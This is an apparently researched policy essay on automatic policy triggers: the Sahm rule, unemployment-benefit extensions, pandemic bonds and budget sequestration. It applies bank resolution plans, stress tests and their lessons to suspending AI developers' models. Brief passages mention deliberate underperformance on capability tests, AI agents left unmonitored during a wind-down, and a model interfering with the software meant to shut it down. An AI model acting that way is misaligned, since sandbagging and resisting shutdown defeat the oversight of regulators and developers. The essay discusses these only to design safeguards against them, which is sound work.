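*The Extent and Composition of Automatic Stabilization in EU Countries* (Coady, De Poli and colleagues, 2023) simulates a 5% fall in every household's income before taxes and benefits, under the tax and benefit rules of 2019. Automatic stabilisers absorbed 41.3% of the loss across the European Union. At that rate, a household that lost €1,000 of earnings would be about €587 worse off. Income tax accounted for 29.3 percentage points of the stabilisation, social insurance contributions for 10.2 and benefits for only 1.8.

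Benefits did so little partly because the simulation cut everyone's income without any job losses. *Automatic stabilizers and economic crisis* (Dolls, Fuest and Peichl, 2012) compared that kind of shock with a rise in unemployment. When all incomes fell by the same percentage, stabilisers absorbed 38% of the loss in the EU and 32% in the United States. When unemployment rose instead, they absorbed 47% and 34%. Layoffs caused by AI would look more like the second case, at least until people's unemployment benefits ran out.

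Governments can also cancel the effect of automatic stabilisers with later decisions. In *Fiscal Consolidation and Automatic Stabilization*, Dolls, Fuest and colleagues measured the combined effect of stabilisers and new policies. They found that the share of income shocks absorbed in the euro zone fell from 48% in 2008 to 24% in 2011, as governments tightened their budgets. In some of the hardest-hit countries, the combined changes in taxes and benefits made people's losses worse in some years.

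### The five parts of a trigger

Income tax needs no trigger, because it rises and falls smoothly with income. Most proposals for AI involve a step that starts at a particular point. A law of that kind has to specify:

- an indicator, which is the figure that counts and who publishes it;
- a threshold;
- an action;
- an end condition, which says when the action stops;
- a waiver, which says who can block or delay the action, and how.

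### The Sahm rule

The best-known recent example comes from the economist Claudia Sahm, who worked at the Federal Reserve when she devised it in 2019. Sahm, in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, proposed sending people money automatically at the start of a recession. Her indicator is the average US unemployment rate over the latest three months, U. The trigger is met in month t when:

U(t) − min[U(t−1), …, U(t−12)] ≥ 0.50 percentage points

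In May, June and July 2024 the unemployment rate was 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%, an average of 4.13%. The lowest three-month average of the previous year was 3.60%. The difference was 0.53 percentage points, so the rule signalled a recession.

Under Sahm's proposal, the government would then pay out 0.7% of GDP. Every adult would get the same amount, and parents would get an extra half of that amount for each child. In 2024 that would have meant roughly $200 billion, or about $670 per adult. A second payment would follow only if unemployment rose by at least two points. Later payments would shrink as unemployment fell from its peak, and would stop once it was within two points of its rate before the recession. If the rate was 5% before the recession, peaked at 10% and had fallen to 9%, the payment would be (9 − 5 − 2) / (10 − 5 − 2), or two-thirds, of the original.

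The proposal doesn't settle which unemployment rate the two points are measured from, so a statute would have to specify it. The proposal's summary uses the rate at the first payment, but this worked example uses the rate before the recession. Because the rule triggers payments only after unemployment has risen, the two baselines could differ by half a point or more, and the choice between them could shift the end of payments by months.

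Sahm found that, with the figures available at the time, the rule would have been triggered within four months of the start of every recession since 1970, and never outside one. The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) lists a false signal in November 1976, possibly because the report used revised data. The rule describes a pattern in a small number of recessions, and the report warns that there is no theoretical reason for it to work.

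The signal of July 2024 was false. The economy had grown at an annual rate of 2.8% in the previous quarter, and by April 2026 the committee that dates American recessions had not declared one for 2024 or 2025, according to DataSetIQ's *The Sahm Rule Explained*. Sahm had doubted the signal in advance, telling Fortune (2024) that the pandemic and immigration had changed the supply of workers and made the labour market look weaker than it was. *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) reported that on the day the rule was triggered, she said she was not concerned that a recession had begun. But immigration only partly explained the signal, because almost two-thirds of the previous year's rise in unemployment came from people who had lost their jobs.

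Several bills in Congress would have tied spending to the rule. AEI's *Democrats’ Automatic Stimulus Proposals Undermine the Administration’s “Strongest Economy” Claims* (2024) points out that the bills cited the rule without qualification, so they would have started paying recession benefits in a growing economy. A trigger that could release $200 billion by mistake should require much stronger evidence than one that only convenes a meeting.

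To avoid this problem, Sahm had suggested that Congress could settle the size of the payments and prepare the computer systems in advance, then vote on whether to send the money when the trigger was met. Congress could then have voted against sending payments in 2024. The preparation would still save much of the time that fully automatic payments would. In 2008 the tax authorities needed about 60 days to program their systems after the details were settled.

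In the Great Recession, automatic payments would have helped most by lasting longer than the aid Congress passed. Congress approved its first rebates in February 2008, two months before the Sahm rule would have triggered payments. But it let the last broad tax cut for households expire in early 2013, when unemployment was still 2.7 percentage points above its level before the recession.

### Extended unemployment benefits

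Most American states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks. A permanent programme, Extended Benefits, adds 13 or 20 weeks when a state's unemployment is high enough. Brookings' *Unemployment insurance extended benefits will lapse too soon without policy changes* describes the default trigger, which uses the share of insured workers claiming benefits. That share must average at least 5% over 13 weeks and be 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. States can add other triggers, including one based on the ordinary unemployment rate.

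Since the early 1980s, the default indicator has counted only people on regular benefits, so workers who stay unemployed long enough to move to a benefit extension are no longer counted. Long-term unemployment can therefore make the indicator fall.

This happened in Minnesota, which began paying extended benefits in May 2020. By December the official rate had fallen to 4.80%, so the extra weeks ended. Bell, Hedin and colleagues calculate in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* that the rate would have been 7.41%, and rising, if it had included people on extensions. More than 25,000 Minnesotans were receiving the benefits in the final week. Across 33 states and territories, more than 300,000 people were using the programme when it switched off. Many could soon claim other benefits, but only because Congress passed a separate extension.

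Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber, in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration*, simulated 18 automatic designs for 2001 to 2015 and compared them with the temporary extensions that Congress passed. For the same total cost, Congress put more of the money into weak labour markets than the automatic designs would have. Designs with a Sahm trigger did worse on this measure because the trigger can fire while unemployment is still very low. Triggers based on each state's own data also gave many false alarms.

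But Congress let emergency benefits lapse seven times between 2002 and 2012. One lapse came when unemployment was nearly 10%, according to Senator Bennet's office (2024). In January 2014 the maximum extension fell from 67 weeks to none. Together with the history of 2008, this suggests that legislators respond reasonably well at the start of a crisis, when public attention is high, and that a trigger is more useful for keeping aid going than for starting it.

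### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds and similar contracts that would provide up to $425 million if an epidemic struck poor countries. Investors received regular payments and would lose some or all of their money if the epidemic met certain conditions. For a coronavirus, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), all of these had to be true:

- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began;
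- there were at least 250 cases, and at least 250 deaths in the countries the bank lends to;
- more than one country had at least 20 deaths;
- laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of cases;
- cases in those countries were growing exponentially.

China reported the COVID-19 outbreak to the World Health Organization on December 31, 2019, so the 12 weeks ended on March 24. The outbreak first met the growth condition on March 31, but checking it required another two weeks of data. The firm that did the calculation reported on April 17 that every condition had been met. Ten days later the bank divided $195.84 million, the most it could pay for a coronavirus, among 64 countries. That was almost four months after the first report, and the last of the money reached the recipients in September.

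Outbreaks become more expensive to respond to with delay. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that an effective response to Ebola in 2014 would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million a month after that.

The bonds paid nothing for the Ebola outbreak that began in Congo in 2018. By July 2019 it had killed about 1,700 people, but the contract required 20 deaths in a second country, and Uganda had only a few. The same World Bank facility gave $50 million to fight the outbreak from a smaller cash fund, which a committee could spend at its discretion.

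The bonds have a partial defence. Poor countries had reported only 4,653 COVID-19 cases, 0.62% of the world's total, when the trigger was met, so the money came fairly early in their own epidemics. Donors had also paid $107.2 million in premiums, much less than the bonds paid out. But Meenan's *The future of pandemic financing* points out that the 4,653 cases came from 59 countries, so there were other signs of a severe crisis much sooner. It adds that with a slightly different pattern of reported cases, the growth condition might never have been met. The bank did not renew the bonds when they expired in July 2020.

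Investors were bound to want strict conditions, because they needed to know exactly when they would lose their money. Adding conditions also makes a payout less likely, which lowers the premium. These conditions made the bonds possible to sell, but also made them slow to pay out.

### The Budget Control Act

The third case is a set of automatic spending cuts that lawmakers hoped would never take effect. In 2011, after a dispute over the limit on federal borrowing, Congress capped much of its own spending for ten years and told a 12-member committee to find at least $1.2 trillion in further savings. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* explains that without a deal, the caps would fall and other spending would be cut every year. Half the cuts would fall on defence, which Republicans wanted to protect, and half on other programmes, many of which mattered more to Democrats.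 The threat was meant to make both sides compromise.

The committee gave up in November 2011. Congress then postponed the first cuts from January to March 2013 and cancelled two months' worth, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011*. The remaining cuts took effect. In April the aviation agency put air traffic controllers on unpaid leave, which delayed flights. Within a week Congress passed a law that let the agency move money to end the delays, but it gave no such help to programmes where the effects of the cuts were less visible.

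Congress raised the caps in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019, and the Congressional Research Service's *Were the Discretionary Spending Caps Effective?* finds that this offset some or all of the automatic reductions. Legislators could also avoid the caps by labelling spending as an emergency or as overseas military operations. The Senate Budget Committee put the total labelled as emergency spending at $180 billion and the total labelled as overseas military operations at $723 billion.

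The law had some lasting effect. The first two changes to it included savings elsewhere to offset their cost, and the Congressional Research Service (2015) reports that Congress extended the automatic cuts to mandatory programmes, such as Medicare payments to hospitals, beyond their original end date. But the trigger failed to force agreement. Each side apparently found the cuts easier to accept than the other side's terms, and both knew they could soften the cuts later.

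### Why triggers misfire and why legislatures undo them

Lawmakers usually choose an indicator because it has moved with the problem in the past, but it can stop doing so. Immigration weakened the link between unemployment and recessions in 2024, and long-term unemployment reversed the link between benefit claims and need in 2020.

Late data is harder to avoid, because the usual way to prevent false alarms is to wait for more data. If unemployment jumped by one point in a single month, Sahm's three-month average would rise by only 0.33 points, and the rule would not trigger until the following month. A month's delay matters little in a recession, but a month of an intelligence explosion could bring as much progress as most of a year does at today's pace.

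Once money depends on a number, people may try to game it. Those who report the number or decide what counts towards it often have an interest in the outcome, as Congress did when it chose which spending to label as an emergency.

Legislatures tend to undo triggers that take something away from people who can organise. A 1997 law tied doctors' Medicare fees to a formula that soon required cuts, and Congress overrode the cuts 17 times before abolishing the formula in 2015. By contrast, Social Security benefits have risen automatically with prices since 1975, and Congress has never ended the automatic increases. If this pattern holds for AI, automatic income support will probably survive, while wealthy companies will fight automatic limits on them as soon as the limits take effect.

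### If-then commitments

AI companies have written triggers for themselves, usually called "if-then commitments". Holden Karnofsky gave them that name in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In one of his examples, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must ensure that users could not easily get it to do so. The attraction is that people who disagree about when such a model will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what to do if it does.

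Some AI companies already tie their safeguards to thresholds in what their models can do. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed with similar policies. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Acting before the risk was proven was sensible, since proof might have come only after an attack.

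The safeguards were practical to adopt, but stopping development would not have been. Under its original policy, Anthropic would pause training if a model's abilities got ahead of the company's safety measures. In February 2026 it replaced this with a weaker promise, under which slowing down depends largely on its rivals, such as whether it has a clear lead over them. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI had added a related clause in 2025, which lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

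In terms of the five parts, Anthropic gave itself a broad waiver, and whether it applies depends on what its competitors do. This is reasonable for a single company, but if every developer adopts the same clause, all of them can keep going because the others have. Mengesha and colleagues add that outsiders cannot reliably confirm when a model has crossed a developer's threshold, and they want governments to verify and enforce the commitments. If a law bound all developers in a country, they could no longer use domestic competitors as an excuse, though they could still point to rivals abroad.

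### Triggers for jobs, taxes and AI development

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a safety net that expands automatically when measures of AI's effect on workers pass preset levels. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) matches policies to the severity of the disruption, and includes taxes on computing or on the tokens that models produce. It sets no thresholds, so politicians would still have to decide how severe the disruption was. For AI development itself, Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given period.

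| | OpenAI's safety net | Chan and colleagues' growth limit |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Measures of AI's effect on work, still to be developed | The growth of AI capabilities, with no measure chosen |
| Threshold | Preset, but no figure yet | No figure yet |
| Action | Temporary help such as longer unemployment benefits, wage insurance and cash | A condition on continued development or deployment |
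| End condition | Help phases out when conditions stabilise | Open |
| Waiver | Open | Open |

Both are early ideas, so the gaps are no surprise, but filling them would be difficult.

For the safety net, the first problem is deciding which job losses AI caused. Companies may blame AI for layoffs to impress investors, or not mention it to avoid criticism. Since 2025 New York has asked employers that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if automation was a reason, and hardly any ticked it in the first year. It would be simpler to help people who lose their jobs for any reason, using overall unemployment as the indicator.

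The unemployment rate could also miss much of the damage. Suppose 170 million people are in the labour force, 4% of them are unemployed, and AI eliminates a million jobs. If everyone who loses a job looks for another, the rate rises to about 4.6%, which triggers the Sahm rule. If half of them give up looking, it rises to only 4.3%, which is too little to trigger it. Unemployment could also rise by 0.4 points a year for a decade, from 4% to 8%, without triggering the rule, because the rule only compares the rate with its level over the previous 12 months. An AI trigger should therefore also include the share of adults who have jobs, and compare it with a fixed starting year.

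The end condition would need just as much care, because "when conditions stabilise" could be met when unemployment stops rising at 9%. *Macroeconomic Effects of UI Extensions at Short and Long Durations* (Acosta, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) finds that extending benefits has minimal effects on unemployment when they already last a long time, but substantial effects when they are short. A false alarm in normal times, when benefits are typically shorter, could therefore do more harm than an extra extension in a slump.

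The growth limit is harder to specify because even METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic was too uncertain to settle a legal dispute. A company could also keep its measured progress low by testing its best model late or by deliberately putting less effort into the official tests.

Auditors could more easily check a limit on the computing power a developer uses for automated research. But at the recent rate of software improvement, the same chips can do more than six times as much work after a year. The limit would have to fall steadily to keep the same effect, and someone would have to keep measuring how quickly software is improving. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could design such a mechanism to slow every developer except one it favours.

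These difficulties make the growth limit poorly suited to a fully automatic law. The law could instead automatically require a developer to give inspectors its internal results within a few days if the indicator rises rapidly. The burden of this requirement is small enough to justify on uncertain evidence, and the results would give officials the information they need to decide on stronger measures.

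### Deciding for people who will know more

The main democratic objection to self-executing triggers is that they let today's legislators decide for people who will understand the situation better. In 2019 nobody knew that a pandemic and a surge in immigration would distort the Sahm rule. Legislators writing an AI trigger in 2027 would know even less about an economy in which AI did most research.

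Like any law, one with a trigger binds people in the future to some extent, and a later legislature can repeal it. The trigger changes what happens if legislators do nothing, which can help when they are deadlocked or short of time. By the time the threshold is crossed, it will also be clear who stands to gain, so the winning companies and groups will have more reason to block a rule they might have accepted beforehand.

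Supporters answer the objection by adding an override clause, which lets legislators stop the action, and a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless they renew it. How well an override works depends on the constitution. In 1983 the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't cancel executive actions without sending the president a bill to sign or veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency declaration on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and they lacked the two-thirds majority to overrule him. An American override clause could therefore fail against a president who wanted the action to continue.

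An end condition based on the indicator works badly for a power that officials might want to keep. A sunset clause protects better against abuse, because the government has to win a vote to extend the power. But a sunset clause can also end a policy at the worst time, as happened when unemployment benefits lapsed, so it works badly for policies people depend on.

The two kinds of AI trigger therefore need opposite defaults. Income support should continue until employment recovers unless legislators vote to stop it, because a false alarm would mostly waste money. An automatic restriction on AI development should expire after a few weeks unless legislators vote to extend it. The law should schedule that vote in advance so that nobody can block it by refusing to call it.

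## What can bank resolution plans and stress tests teach?

Bank regulators use automatic triggers too, and they also require each large bank to plan, while it is still healthy, how the authorities could wind it down. Few other industries have this duty. A government that had to stop an AI developer's models would want a similar plan.

The duty to plan for a bank's failure dates from the 2008 financial crisis. When Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September, credit markets froze around the world. Governments then rescued other large banks with public money because they had no way to close those banks without similar damage. In 2011 the G20 countries endorsed a common standard for resolution, which means managing a bank's failure so that vital services continue and investors, rather than taxpayers, bear the losses.

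### What a resolution plan contains

A US rule of 2024, which Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) describes, asks a large bank to set out:

- a scenario in which it fails, and a strategy for the authorities to follow from that day until they have sold or closed everything;
- the parts of the business that they could sell separately;
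- the key staff, computer systems and related companies it depends on;
- what it would tell customers and others;
- the likely effect of its failure on the economy.

The bank files this plan with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes over failed banks. The largest banking groups also file a plan for the whole group. If regulators reject that plan and the group doesn't fix the problems, they can limit its growth and eventually make it sell businesses. In 2016 they rejected the plans of five of the eight largest American banks, and restricted Wells Fargo's expansion for several months after rejecting its second attempt too. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026) reports no shortcomings in the latest plans from the eight largest American banks and 56 foreign ones.

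A plan also needs someone to absorb the losses. The international standard requires the world's most important banks to have equity and long-term debt worth at least 18% of their assets, with risky assets counting for more than safe ones. In a "bail-in", the authorities cancel some of this debt and turn the rest into shares. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, $80 billion of deposits, $12 billion of long-term debt and $8 billion of equity. If it loses $10 billion, its shareholders lose everything and its long-term lenders lose $2 billion. The remaining $10 billion of debt becomes equity, and the bank can reopen without any loss to depositors.

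Two bank failures in 2008 show the difference this debt can make. Washington Mutual, with about $300 billion of assets, had enough of it to cover all its losses, and its failure cost the deposit insurance fund nothing. IndyMac, a tenth of the size, had none, and its failure cost the fund more than $12 billion. Martin Gruenberg, then the FDIC's chairman, made this comparison in Brookings' *The resolution of large regional banks and lessons learned with Martin Gruenberg* (2023), though he acknowledged other factors also mattered.

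### Prompt corrective action

American regulators also have to intervene before a bank fails. In the 1980s they had let many troubled savings banks stay open while their losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with a system called prompt corrective action, which ties the regulators' response to a bank's capital, roughly the amount by which its assets exceed its debts. These were the main thresholds in 2011:

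| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital as a share of all assets | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Stricter measures, which can include replacing managers |
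| Critically undercapitalised | No separate threshold | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

The system did poorly in its first big test. GAO's *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011), an audit for Congress, found that 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories between 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and every failure cost the insurance fund money. The typical loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without ever crossing a threshold. After adjusting for the banks' condition, the auditors found no statistically significant benefit.

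The main problem was that capital is a late signal, because borrowers stop paying before a bank records the loss. Nearly half of the 270 banks failed within two quarters of becoming undercapitalised. Unpaid loans, a shortage of quickly sellable assets, and heavy lending to one sector all gave one to two years' warning. More than 80% of the banks that failed had been on a watch list, for over a year on average, but in many cases regulators took no formal action until the last days. In a second audit, the Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) also blamed the reliance on capital, along with the sudden downturn.

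Regulators still valued the system. It helped state officials close banks despite political pressure, and the 90-day limit gave buyers time to inspect a failing bank, which raised their bids. GAO recommended adding earlier triggers rather than abolishing the existing ones. This recommendation is sensible, but earlier triggers produce more false alarms.

### The stress tests of 2009 to 2011

By early 2009, investors didn't know which American banks could survive the recession, so the Federal Reserve and other regulators tested the 19 largest, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets. In the harsher of two scenarios, the economy shrank by 3.3% in 2009, unemployment averaged 10.3% in 2010, and house prices fell by 22% in 2009 and 7% in 2010.

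The regulators published the results for each bank on May 7, 2009. They projected about $600 billion of losses over two years and found that ten banks needed more capital. The total shortfall was $185 billion, or $75 billion after counting what the banks had already raised or earned that year. The banks had six months to raise the rest, and the Treasury promised to supply whatever private investors would not. Nine of the ten raised enough themselves, while GMAC, a car finance company, needed more public money.

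Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York later found that investors had already guessed which banks were short of capital, but learned the size of the shortfalls from the results. The Treasury's promise meant that a bad result would not start a run. The test wasn't especially harsh, since its adverse scenario assumed 8.9% unemployment in 2009 and the actual average was 9.3%. Confidence might have recovered anyway, because the Federal Reserve was also lending on a huge scale, but the test gave private investors enough detail to put in their own money.

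European regulators had much less success. In July 2010 they tested 91 banks and failed seven, with a combined shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. In July 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed comfortably, but governments had to rescue it within three months. Neither test included a default by a euro-zone government, the event investors feared most. Some of the governments that would have had to support their banks were also running out of money, so a more realistic test could have started a panic unless someone else had guaranteed the capital the banks needed.

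### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and venture capital firms, had $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had grown so fast that it filed its first resolution plan only that December. Regulators were still reviewing the plan when the bank failed three months later.

On March 8, 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds that had fallen in value as interest rates rose. *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Regional Bank Failures of 2023* (Gruenberg, 2024) reports that customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, nearly 30% of the bank's deposits, and had arranged to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. More than 90% of the deposits were above the insurance limit. California closed the bank on the morning of March 10. The bank had run out of cash before its reported capital fell far enough to trigger prompt corrective action.

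The plan gave the FDIC basic information, but not what it needed to sell a bank over a weekend. According to Brookings, Gruenberg's list of what was missing included plans for keeping key staff and a data room that the bank could quickly fill with information for bidders. SVB also had too little long-term debt to protect its depositors. Regulators later proposed requiring all banks with at least $100 billion of assets to have such debt, so that the debt's holders would bear losses before depositors or the insurance fund, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) explains.

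The law normally requires the FDIC to choose the option that costs its insurance fund least, so uninsured depositors would probably lose money. When customers of similar banks realised this, they began to withdraw their own deposits. On Sunday, March 12, the authorities invoked the "systemic risk exception" to protect every depositor at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had failed that day. Invoking the exception required two-thirds majorities on the boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, and the agreement of the Treasury secretary, who had to consult the president. The FDIC estimated the cost at $15.8 billion and charged it to other banks.

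The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* criticises both Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) and its supervisors. SVB failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals, and it changed its assumptions about interest rates and withdrawals in ways that made the risks look smaller. Supervisors saw some of the problems but kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus. They planned to downgrade the bank's rating for interest rate risk, but it collapsed before they did. The Federal Reserve's stress test would probably not have helped, because SVB was not due to take part until 2024 and the scenarios of the time had interest rates falling or staying low.

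The Financial Stability Board's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review by an international group of financial authorities, found that the FDIC could quickly set up temporary "bridge" banks because its staff had planned and rehearsed them. This preparation helped even though nobody had a finished plan for SVB.

### Why Switzerland set its plan aside

Credit Suisse was a better test of planning because the authorities had been preparing for its failure since the summer of 2022. By Sunday, March 19, 2023, the Swiss regulator, FINMA, had valued the bank twice, drafted the legal orders and shared them with foreign regulators. FINMA could have wiped out the shareholders and converted more than 50 billion Swiss francs of debt into shares. The bank would then have reopened on Monday with core capital of about 44% of its risk-weighted assets, far more than it needed.

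Instead, the government arranged for UBS to buy its rival Credit Suisse. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs, while holders of 16 billion francs of its riskiest bonds got nothing. An emergency decree stopped shareholders of either bank from voting on the deal. The government guaranteed up to 9 billion francs of UBS's possible losses, although UBS gave up the guarantee that August without using it. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that cancelling the bonds had been unlawful, and FINMA appealed.

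Credit Suisse's immediate problem was that customers no longer trusted it, and extra capital might not have brought them back. Swiss officials also feared that imposing losses on bondholders (a "bail-in") could spread panic, days after the American bank failures. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) saw legal problems with converting bonds that American investors held. But 13 large investors later told reviewers that they had expected a bail-in and thought Credit Suisse's troubles were specific to that bank, so the officials may have overestimated the risk of panic.

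The Financial Stability Board defends the preparations because they gave Switzerland "an executable alternative" if the merger talks failed. The Board wrote the standard it was reviewing, so it has an interest in this conclusion. Still, officials used some of the preparatory work directly. They had already drafted a law to allow lending to a bank in resolution, which let the government create a similar facility for the merger at once. Planning also cut the time FINMA needed to carry out a resolution to five days, from between seven and ten. The evidence that the bail-in would have worked is weaker, since nobody has tried one on a bank of that size and complexity. The Swiss plan also had only one main strategy. Officials had never prepared to sell the whole bank through resolution, so when they preferred a sale, they had to improvise much of the process.

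### Shorter plans in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have since turned against long plans. Some plans run to tens of thousands of pages, according to the American Banker opinion article *Bank resolution planning should promote preparedness not paperwork*. *Resolution Readiness and Lessons Learned from Recent Large Bank Failures* (Hill, 2025), by the FDIC's then acting chairman, argued that the aim should be to sell a failed bank over a weekend, because SVB and Signature kept losing deposits and value while the FDIC ran them. In April 2025 the FDIC stopped requiring plans to include hypothetical failure scenarios and suspended its test of whether a plan was credible.

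In June 2026 the FDIC proposed making these changes permanent. The proposal would remove more than half of the required contents and exempt 16 of the 48 banks the rule covers. The FDIC complained that banks had been writing "lengthy narrative plans" instead of giving it the key information (Seay, 2026). Banks would still have to identify their key staff, map their computer systems, and say at what time of day they process payments. A related proposal would adjust insurance charges for banks that show they can fill a data room quickly or give the FDIC direct access to their data.

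Shifting the focus from documents to abilities fits the experience of 2023, when a data room would have helped more than another scenario. Dropping the credibility test is harder to justify. Fantasy documents can survive if a regulator checks only whether a bank has supplied the required information, because that check could miss a plan that can't work.

### A resolution plan for an AI developer

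An AI developer could fail while still making money, if its model becomes too dangerous to run. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) comes close to a resolution plan for this case. It recommends that developers write and maintain an incident response plan, with thresholds for restricting or withdrawing a model. It doesn't give a regulator the power to reject the plan, and that power would be the main addition from banking.

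The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 shows what such a plan should cover. The FDIC can ask a bank to fill a data room as a demonstration. If a regulator had asked Anthropic for a similar demonstration, it would have learned beforehand that the company couldn't cut off only its foreign users. The plan should also say what evidence would allow a model to be turned back on, because the developer and the government will find that harder to agree on once the model is off.

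Stopping a training run is simpler in some ways, because developers regularly save checkpoints, copies of the unfinished model from which they can resume. If a run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a two-week pause wastes about $67 million, or less if the chips can do other work. During an intelligence explosion, winding down the research around the run would be harder. AI agents might be running experiments, maintaining code and monitoring each other, so the company would need to know which to stop first. If it switched off the monitors before the agents they watched, those agents would be dangerously unmonitored until they too were stopped.

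**Customers who depend on the model.** A failed bank's customers need access to their money by the next business day, and a hospital or bank that relies on an AI model would need a substitute just as quickly if the model were suspended. *Deployment Corrections* suggests limiting access to approved users, returning to an earlier model, or falling back on ordinary software or people, with these arrangements written into contracts. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) proposes that financial firms classify each AI system by how critical it is and how easily they could replace it. It cites a British survey in which about three-quarters of financial firms were using AI by late 2024.

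A plan to move all of an AI developer's customers to its rivals might not work, because the rivals may lack the computing capacity. Suppose three developers handle 40%, 35% and 25% of the market's work, and each is using 80% of its capacity. If the largest had to stop, the other two could take on only about 38% of its work. The plan would need to specify which customers get priority, or let other developers run their models on the largest developer's idle chips.

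When a bank fails, the FDIC takes control of its assets. Nobody has an equivalent role for an AI model's weights, which a bankruptcy court could treat as property to sell to the highest bidder. A resolution plan could list every copy of the weights and name a custodian with the security and staff to protect them. Giving the weights to a government would prevent a reckless sale, but might also give officials a powerful model with few limits on its use. It would be safer to encrypt the weights and divide the key so that the developer, the custodian and a court had to cooperate to use them.

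If a model earns $50 million a day, suspending it for 30 days costs its developer $1.5 billion. A company that can't afford the loss has a reason to hide problems and fight the suspension. A reserve of money set aside in advance would reduce that pressure and could pay for refunds, security and safety staff while the model is off. The developer could also sell bonds that lose value if a regulator suspends its model, which would give investors a reason to monitor the model's safety. But judging by the World Bank's pandemic bonds, investors would probably demand conditions that make losses unlikely. No reserve could pay for a global catastrophe, so the money is mainly useful for making an early shutdown affordable.

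### Who would run the tests?

Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating large AI developers as companies rather than model by model. This suits resolution plans well, because a rule for the whole company could cover research and models that the company never releases. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, proposes minimum federal safety standards for a handful of frontier developers, with independent assurance from the government that they comply. Officials would also receive regular confidential information about the automation of AI research. The scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

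A supervisor could borrow the design of the 2009 test by giving every developer the same scenario. For example, inspectors could secretly disable each developer's usual monitoring system, then give it one hour to stop all internal agents that use a particular model. The supervisor would then publish how long each company took and set a deadline for fixing any weaknesses, while withholding details that would help attackers. It would also need an equivalent of the Treasury's money, such as security engineers who could help a company that failed. Otherwise it might hesitate to publish a bad result, or choose an easy scenario, as the Europeans did.

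The supervisor also needs the power to act on what it finds. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, criticised a proposed US framework in which government testers would evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block the release. If the testers missed their deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Center for American Progress, another think tank, wants the executive branch to be able to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Together these proposals contain most of what a banking-style system needs, but ARI points out that no existing law requires developers' safety practices to be adequate.

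### Where the comparison breaks down

Bank regulators can calculate capital for any bank, but no common measure exists for the danger an AI model poses. Mengesha and colleagues note that developers' published thresholds differ too much for outsiders to compare them. Even though bank regulators had an agreed measure, prompt corrective action usually came too late, and a measure of AI abilities could fall behind faster if the models were improving every week. An AI supervisor should therefore treat warning signs such as failed shutdown drills as reasons to intervene, without waiting for a model to cross an ability threshold.

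The FDIC can also take over a bank without its consent, and it has done so hundreds of times. No US agency has comparable authority over an AI developer or experience running one. A resolution plan, like an incident report, would be of little use if the developer filed it with an office that couldn't act on it.

Models, unlike banks, can also be copied. Once the FDIC controls a bank's accounts, nobody else can run that bank, but a stolen copy of a model would keep working after its developer had switched off every other copy. Developers therefore have to secure their models before an emergency. A failing bank's managers might try to prevent its closure, but a model could itself interfere with the software meant to stop it, so a plan needs at least one method that the model can't reach, such as people who can cut the power.

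When regulators close a bank, its customers mostly move to banks under the same rules. If a government suspended its leading AI developer, customers might move to a foreign rival with weaker safeguards, and that rival could also use the pause to catch up. Banking has this problem too, but most major financial centres follow common minimum standards, and each of the largest banks has a group of regulators from different countries that meets regularly to plan for its failure. But the SEC was not invited to join the group for Credit Suisse until November 2022, four months before the bank's collapse, and joining took some time because its commissioners had to agree to the terms. An AI developer with data centres in several countries would need a similar group that included the right agencies before a crisis.

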